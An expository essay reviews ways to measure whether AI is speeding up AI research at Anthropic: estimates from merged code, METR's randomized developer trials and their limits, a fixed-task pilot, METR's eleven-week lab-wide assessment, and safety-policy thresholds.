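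Kwa goes further and argues that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would require a coding speed-up of more than 23 times and would leave Anthropic's contributors coding for less than 17% of their week. Researchers could check this with a time log. If the contributors still spend about half their time coding, σ is close to 1.

But someone who is sure that good ideas are the bottleneck, and that extra code can't replace them, could accept all of Kwa's algebra and still conclude that Anthropic's staff are merging a lot of code that does little for research. The algebra can't rule this out, because it assumes that people write code only when that is the best use of their time.

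The estimate depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The uplift is 1.87 if that share was 30% and 4.29 if it was 70%. Since 8 is 2 cubed, the uplift is exactly 2 when β is one third, so Kwa's headline claim of more than 2 requires that researchers used to spend over a third of their time coding. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

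Better data on β should be obtainable. METR (2026) surveyed people on how they divide their working time between activities and how much they use AI for each. But β is the share from before AI, so the ideal source would be time sheets that Anthropic's researchers filled in around 2023, if they kept any. The method still needs β from task-duration data, although it seemed to avoid that data's problems, and its answer depends more on β than on anything else in the formula.

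### How much the extra lines are worth

So far, all lines of code have counted equally. But AI probably speeds up routine scripts far more than code that controls an expensive training run, where a mistake could waste weeks. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes, treats the two as hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code.

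Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. An eightfold increase in total code then implies speed-ups of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Researchers would shift about three quarters of their coding time to high-stakes code, since it is now the slow part, and would produce nearly twelve times as much low-stakes code and about four times as much high-stakes code. That output would be as valuable as 6.2 times the old mixture, and the researcher uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49. Varying the original low-stakes share from 30% to 90% of coding time gives uplifts from 2.66 down to 2.33, so uneven speed-ups alone don't bring the estimate below 2.

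Padding might increase the amount of code without increasing productivity. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) argues that if a team's lines of code per developer rise by 40% after it adopts AI, the increase measures verbosity rather than productivity. Replacing 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones improves a program, but would count as a loss if productivity were measured in lines of code.

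Kwa takes an estimate of verbosity from a controlled experiment METR ran in early 2025. Ten developers added more lines on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by a central value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, leaves 4.4 times as much code. The model of mixed code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

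Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain the later growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors. This is a fairly good argument. Even if the first 2.5-fold increase were all padding, output has risen 3.2-fold since, which is still an uplift of 1.8 by the simple formula. But Kwa acknowledges that researchers who produce far more code than they can read may stop noticing when it is bloated. Anthropic could test for this by comparing how much an AI system can delete from samples of its old and new code without changing what the programs do.

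Concise code can also be code that hardly anyone needs, as with the "Cadillac tasks" in METR's transcripts. Kwa gives more examples from METR: a diagram of how all of a project's tasks depend on one another, a web page for watching agents work, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes very low-value code so easy to produce. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic found that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

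Not all such work is trivial. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so presumably nobody would have done it. The fixes were no doubt useful, but they made the product more reliable, not research faster. Kwa's model doesn't treat product code separately. If most of the extra lines are product code, the uplift for Anthropic's researchers is lower than the company-wide count suggests.

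Kwa gives two answers to the concern about barely useful code. The first is that the general formula already allows for some of it, because each extra line is worth less than the one before. The second is that such code has a minimum value. People at METR mostly get a speed-up of less than 25 times on these tasks, so a dashboard that takes an hour with an agent would have taken up to 25 hours by hand. If someone chooses to spend that hour on the dashboard rather than on writing important code by hand, the dashboard must be worth at least an hour of important coding. Each hour of manual work it replaces is therefore worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of important coding. This minimum is low, and it assumes that the person chose sensibly.

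People may not divide their time sensibly, because directing agents is often more fun than writing code used to be and a manager may encourage it. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. People who misjudge their own speed that badly can't be relied on to divide their time well. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with the tools, which isn't a problem for Anthropic's staff, but accepts the general point and expects the distortion to grow as AI gets more useful.

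Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks all this is enough to defeat the argument. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but doesn't think one metric should change anyone's opinion that much. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 than to 8, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

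Some considerations favor a higher figure. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, 2.83 becomes 3.22. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5. But the corrections for wordiness and low value multiply together, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure either, so the amount of code is compatible with any figure from about 1.5 to 3.

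### From faster researchers to a faster laboratory

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift isn't the pace of the laboratory, which also depends on computing power. Kwa converts one into the other with a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which Greenblatt suggests that the pace of research is roughly proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

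Researchers who become 2.83 times as effective but have the same computers make research go 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its rate of progress. By this formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as effective to double the rate.

The exponents are a matter of judgement, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would turn 2.83 into between 1.4 and 2.1. The formula covers only the search for better methods. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those runs larger. Adjusting for this reduces 1.77 to an R&D acceleration of about 1.5, and doubling the overall pace then requires an uplift of 5.3. Kwa omits this adjustment, and so puts Anthropic closer to a doubling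 than Greenblatt's model does.

Starting from Rush's 2.5 instead of 8, the same steps give an R&D acceleration of about 1.2 instead of 1.5. A threefold disagreement about how much useful code Anthropic produces therefore leads to a much smaller disagreement about acceleration. When Mythos Preview came out, Greenblatt guessed, without using the code count, that researcher uplift was about 1.55, which is very close to the uplift Rush's numbers imply.

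By the autumn METR had a more direct estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. This pace is faster than either calculation from the code count, but both calculations hold computing power fixed. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast with no help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra computing power separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

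## The case for relying on controlled experiments

Time logs, transcripts and counts of code record what people did, but not what they would have done without AI. The estimates described so far infer this from a language model's judgement, a comparison with earlier years or an economic formula. Advocates of controlled experiments would rather measure it by having people do a randomly chosen part of their work without AI.

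The choice of which tasks can involve AI has to be random because people don't normally pick those tasks at random. Suppose Mara gives her agent the routine repairs, which take her an hour each, and does the hard ones herself in four hours each. In her log, tasks with AI will take a quarter as long, even if the agent saves her no time. If she turned to the agent only when she was stuck, AI would look less helpful than it is. When a coin flip determines which tasks can involve AI, hard tasks are equally likely to be in either group. Any difference in average time must then come from AI or from chance, and with enough tasks, statisticians can work out how big a difference chance would plausibly produce.

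Controlled experiments are attractive because they require few assumptions. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI lets researchers estimate its effect without guessing how long a task would have taken by hand or relying on a theory of how research works.

Researchers ran trials like this on the first coding assistants. In an early trial, Peng and colleagues hired programmers through the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a later trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The average gain was 26%, mostly among junior staff, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. These assistants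 were much less capable than agents, which *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) treats as a second generation of tools.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that both trials had weaknesses. The smaller trial's task, a simple web server, is unlike most professional work, and a model's training data probably includes many examples of it. The larger trial used real work but counted pull requests, which can rise without any gain in productivity. METR designed its own trial to avoid both problems by using real tasks that developers defined before random assignment.

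### METR's trial of early 2025

Sixteen experienced developers took part between February and June 2025. Each contributed regularly to a large open-source project, and on average they had worked on it for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do jobs they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

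Each developer listed tasks, splitting any that would take more than about two hours where possible, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

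The developers did the tasks in any order and wrote down their active time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for but not time spent waiting for the review. They usually recorded their screens as well, so METR could check the times they reported. On the tasks with both measures, AI lengthened the work by 24% according to the developers' reports and by 25% according to the recordings, so poor timekeeping can't explain the result.

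They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the effect of AI by fitting this equation:

log T = a + b × A + d × log F + noise

T is the active time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast removes a lot of the noise, because a task forecast to take three hours usually takes longer than one forecast to take 20 minutes, with or without AI. Including it can't bias the result, because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

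The proportional change in time due to AI is exp(b) − 1. METR estimated b at about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times would have given 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks.

The slowdown persisted when METR tested whether problems with the trial could explain it. A few developers left tasks unfinished, but those who finished all their tasks were still slowed by 21%. Reviewers hadn't reviewed 27 of the pull requests by the end of the trial, so METR used average times for the changes that would follow review. Even under extreme assumptions about those times, the slowdown was at least 14%. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings of no-AI tasks that METR examined.

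It is much less certain that other developers would have been slower too. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation among similar developers and tasks, but not for other differences between trials. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that the effect of AI varies from trial to trial about as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, 95% of repeat trials with the same AI would produce results between 55% less time and 193% more. The probability of a slowdown on average is then between 66% and 79%.

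### How wrong the developers were

Before they began, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes with it and later thought they had taken 80, but the trial's estimate is 119.

Outsiders' predictions were even less accurate. METR gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for predicting the result accurately. On average, the economics experts predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

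Developers could misjudge how AI affected their speed, even on work they had just done, because each completed only about 15 tasks and never did the same task both with and without AI. On a two-hour task, a 19% slowdown is 23 minutes, which is easy to miss when tasks vary so much in length. Screen recordings also show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible. Some found this less tiring, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Some may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier.

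The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They also had some idea of where AI would help. On tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, it didn't slow them down, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. A team could sensibly ask its staff which tasks to give to AI, but it shouldn't rely on their estimates of how much faster AI makes them overall.

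The trial gives a good reason to distrust the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported, but it can't be used to correct that figure. The developers in the trial believed their time savings factor was 1.25, and the measured factor was 0.84, so they were too optimistic by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the fourfold gain by 1.5 would give about 2.7. But Anthropic's researchers were judging their output, not their time, and were using much better tools on different work, so their error could be far larger or smaller.

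### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn against relying on any one piece of that evidence, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each.

Over-optimism must be part of the explanation. Using AI was optional, so developers who noticed it was wasting their time could have stopped. In the recordings METR checked, developers went without AI on only about 16% of the tasks that allowed it.

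The developers also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they considered themselves expert in. Large, old projects have many unwritten rules, such as which odd-looking line must stay because old data depends on it, and a model had no way to learn them. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor. This is consistent with METR's finding that contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers on some of METR's own pull requests. A maintainer who can do in an hour what takes a newcomer five may not gain much from a newcomer's help.

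The AI was unreliable as well. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to produce a fix, then threw everything away and wrote the fix by hand.

METR thinks it unlikely that outdated models or an unfamiliar editor caused the slowdown. Lack of practice with AI tools is harder to rule out. Over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, more practice made no clear difference, but the one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to take about 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including his tasks reduced the time saving to roughly zero. Two developers are far too few to settle whether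 practice changes the effect.

Another possibility is that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. If the extra code was useful, for instance because it included more thorough tests, then comparing times understates the benefit of AI. However, the developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The 47% is also evidence against inferring productivity from the amount of code, since the tasks with more code took longer.

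It's unclear how much of this applies to AI research. Like METR's developers, researchers at a laboratory know their own code well, but much of that code is new and they may soon throw it away. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI helping a lot on small, new projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also far behind the models that laboratories use now, so the 19% figure is mostly of historical interest. The finding that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect so badly will probably hold up longer, because it depends less on the model they used.

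### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were beginning to use agents such as Claude Code. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, where they also explained why they didn't trust them. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again chose at random which tasks could involve AI.

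| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both groups' intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled the two groups and estimated a saving of 6%. METR (2026) believes AI was probably helping developers more by then than it had a year before, mainly because of what developers said in conversation. However, it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

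The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time for ten developers and 50% for another ten, for an average saving of 30%. If eight of the second group refuse, the average among the remaining twelve is about 17%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for those twelve, but they are no longer typical of developers.

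Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

A few tasks like that can greatly change the overall saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of about two thirds. METR's equation gives each task equal weight regardless of length, so it would give a saving of about 42%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the saving is 10% by either method.

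Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI. One finished none of his no-AI tasks. Refusals and withheld tasks limit which work the trial covers, but unfinished tasks can bias its comparison of work done with and without AI. If developers skip the longest no-AI tasks, the finished ones will be shorter on average, and working without AI will look faster than it is. Developers also reported that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, sometimes differed with and without AI.

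METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks that rising expectations of AI did more to discourage people from taking part, but that the lower rate probably contributed. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the ten returning developers were willing to come back for a third of the pay, and the other six may have had more to lose by giving up AI. The change from 19% more time to 18% less therefore does not measure how much AI improved between the trials.

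Agents made it difficult even to record the time. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for 45 minutes while it runs, and spends ten minutes checking the result. Her active time on the task is 15 minutes. Recording the full hour would hide most of the time the agent saved her, while forgetting the checking and recording only five minutes would exaggerate the savings. The first trial was much less affected because its developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI.

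METR concludes that the true savings were probably larger than measured. TFD roughly estimates how much larger. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour, the saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest, and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD calculates that if half the tasks and half the developers were missing from the data, and the missing ones resembled the most favourable of those included, the saving would be about 20%.

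TFD uses assumptions that favour a large saving, including the one-hour cutoff, and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. Even so, the figure could be too low. The tasks that developers withheld may have been unlike any they submitted. If AI does a 20-hour job in two hours, for example, it saves 90% of the time. The data can't show whether the 20% is too low, because they leave out the most informative tasks.

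The people who gain most from AI are the most likely to leave controlled trials, so the trials become less accurate as AI improves. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to track AI research, and METR expects the distortion to grow.

### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can stop participants from withholding tasks by assigning the tasks themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot of this design. Every participant had to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new examples). METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active time.

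Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4 is about 1.8).

The design avoids most of the problems in the follow-up. Participants did not choose the task, and none had to work without AI, so they had less reason to refuse. The script's running time is a better measure of success than the amount of code, because using the AI to build an unnecessary dashboard would not have improved it. The task is also closer to AI research than fixing bugs in an old open-source project is.

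But the pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, and nobody did the task by hand, so 1.8 doesn't measure the gain from using AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5 times as fast at this task as people working by hand, then people with Fable 5 were about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 was no help, they were 1.8 times as fast.

METR could build a longer comparison by testing each new model against the previous one and multiplying the results, but the errors would multiply too. If four comparisons in a row were each 20% too high, the combined result would be about twice the true value. Eventually a model would also need only a few minutes to make the script as fast as it can get, and METR would need a new task, on which the earlier ratios might have been different.

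The 1.8 also depends on when METR stopped the clock. People speeding up a program often find the big improvements first and gain less from each further hour. If participants with Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last few hours, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large time saving. The clock also counted only active human time, so a participant whose agent worked unattended could make progress without using any of the eight hours.

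METR also made most of the choices that require judgement, including what to optimize and how to score it, before anyone started work. METR's other tests suggest that models are better at coding than at tasks that call for judgement, so the same change of model would probably speed up a researcher's whole week of work by less than 1.8 times.

### What each design gives up

A fixed-task trial can still include people working by hand, as the web server trial did. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, and two or three people attempted each paper. The order was random and set in advance, so nobody could save the difficult papers for the agent. However, five people is a very small sample,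 and all five also co-wrote the study, which made them unlikely to drop out but also unlikely to be indifferent to the result.

Paying people to do tasks without AI is expensive. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the 246 tasks in METR's first trial would cost about $74,000. Halving the width of a confidence interval requires roughly four times as many tasks, which would cost about $300,000 at the same rate. The tasks that matter most are also the most expensive to test, since a job that takes two hours with AI may take 20 without it.

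*we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests avoiding this cost by having someone estimate how long each task would take without AI. Engineers would do about 50 tasks with the latest AI, averaging an hour each, for around $10,000 per new model. One task might be to write a basic JavaScript interpreter, with an estimate of 80 hours by hand. This method gives up the measured comparison that was the reason for running an experiment. It would still be useful for tracking changes from one model to the next, because any error in the 80-hour estimate is the same for every model and doesn't affect the ratio between their speedups.

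Another option is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that some use AI for everything and others don't use it at all. Participants would have less reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial, and could choose their work and run several agents at once as they normally do. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part if they might have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because they would no longer compare each developer's work with AI to her own work without it. With eight people in each group, one exceptionally fast person could change the answer.

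METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People may agree to give up AI for a few days when they wouldn't for months, and researchers could make sure that they finish what they start. But some of AI's benefits and harms take longer than a few days to appear. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library. AI produced no statistically significant speedup, but the engineers who used it scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, an effect that timing the work alone would have missed.

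Researchers running a trial have to choose what to measure, and their choices vary widely. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, with a typical study using five. They conclude that AI can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple, universal answer. Time is among the easier things to measure, but it isn't always what a team cares about, which is why METR asked separately about speed and value in its 2026 survey. Random assignment can show whether AI affected the outcome researchers measured, but they still have to justify their choice of outcome.

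## The case for measuring the pace of a whole laboratory

A laboratory closes tickets and merges code in order to build better models. Someone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research could therefore measure how fast the models improve instead of how long the tasks take. If a company's models gain as much ability in one year as they used to gain in two, its research has sped up, regardless of the hours recorded for individual tasks.

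The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require converting some other measure into the pace of research. To estimate that pace from merged code, Kwa had to assume how much of their time researchers used to spend coding, how well code replaces other work, and how much labour matters compared with computing power. The progress of the models already reflects all three. Models will improve at much the same rate as before if engineers merge eight times as much code but most of it is for dashboards. They will improve faster if AI helps a researcher choose a better experiment, even though no ticket or commit would show it. This approach also doesn't require anyone to work without AI, because the laboratory's own past takes the place of a control group.

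AI may not be the only reason a laboratory's pace has changed. The company may also have bought more computers, hired better people or found an easier line of research. People who favour measuring the whole laboratory therefore still want task data, to help explain why the pace changed.

### What a laboratory would have to record

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They recommend using the metrics together, because each can change for reasons other than automation.

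The metric closest to the pace of research is compute efficiency. It measures how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given score. If a company needs half as much as last year, its efficiency has doubled. But the computing power needed to score 50% could keep falling while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale with 30 times the computing power. A company that only bought more computers could therefore look as if it had found better methods.

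Records of how researchers divide their time would help explain a change of pace. If researchers spent less time on ordinary research work and more on prompting AI systems and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation, though not proof, because a change in a company's priorities also changes how its staff spend their time.

Capital's share of spending is the cost of computing for research divided by everything the company spends on research. If a company spends $600 million a year on computing for research and $400 million on research staff and other research costs, capital's share is 60%. Spending another $500 million on running research agents would raise the share to 73%, but so would spending that money on a larger training run. To tell these cases apart, Chan and colleagues would also have companies report how they divide their computing power between training,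 experiments, their own agents and customers. If a company's own agents use a growing amount of computing power relative to its customers, automation is a more likely cause than business growth.

Even a complete set of such records could mislead. AI might do nearly all the tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limits the overall pace. The metrics would then show a lot of automation but hardly any acceleration. Automating that last activity could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. This is a good reason to measure research progress directly as well.

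Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Outsiders can't easily check such figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations help corroborate them.

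### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure a whole laboratory from inside. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The data included training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

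METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything non-public. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on Anthropic's scores and on the date when each model became available to most employees. Those dates let METR use a single timeline for public models and models that Anthropic never released.

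The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes how to build such an index from a formula for the chance that a model gets a question right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A program finds the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. METR could use this common scale to compare how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025.

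| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from the scale itself. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, so progress seems 1.9 times as fast. If each point near the top takes only 60% as much improvement as a point lower down, the 19 points are worth 11.4 of the old ones, and progress is only 1.14 times as fast. Whether the points are equal depends on how task difficulty is distributed, which METR had to assume. Most of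 the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone are weak evidence for a doubling. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem with time horizons.

A sudden jump can also look like a faster trend. Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. The unreleased models help test this because they extend the record past the jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

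METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The 1.9 would be too high if the first explanation is right, whereas the second would make Anthropic's own scores the better guide. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks more than other companies do.

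METR based its overall judgement of about two times on both the index and evidence that Anthropic redacted. Not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR has published only part of the reasoning behind its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the cause isn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026.

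The interviews give mixed evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence.

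Twelve times is much more than two, but Cotra argues that the figures are compatible. Better methods are only one source of progress, and larger training runs are the other. Let s be the share of past progress that came from better methods. If training runs keep growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires better methods to arrive g times as fast, where

s × g + (1 − s) = 2, so g = 1 + 1/s

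This gives a g of 2.5 if s is two thirds and 3 if s is a half, which matches Cotra's range. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better methods, and computing power grows only as it did before, researcher uplift must be the square of g, or about 6 to 9. Cotra uses a wider range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to around 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra calls this very uncertain.

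The answer changes if Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, raising labour and experiment computing by the same factor speeds up research by that factor too. A researcher uplift of 2.5 to 3 would then be enough to double the overall pace, and that range includes the 2.83 that Kwa inferred from merged code.

The main question is therefore how much computing power Anthropic's researchers had for experiments. Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of the acceleration assumes that this computing power rose in step with researcher uplift. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that growth in computing power did not accelerate. METR's public conclusion about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can give its researchers more computing power for experiments without growing its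 main training runs any faster. A record of how Anthropic has divided its computing power since 2024, as Chan and colleagues recommend, would answer much of the question.

Part of the disagreement is about what to credit for progress. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made experiments quick to set up, one could count the resulting progress as an effect of AI or, as Tadepalli does, of the computers.

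Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Cotra, the redactions cover the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that they also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take largely on trust METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop a further acceleration over the next year. Publishing everything might not settle the argument, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

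### What Anthropic told the public

AI companies' safety policies address the acceleration of research, but they define it differently. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is closer to a measure of researcher uplift than of the laboratory's pace. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The conditions in Anthropic's July 2026 policy are that progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is a plausible cause.

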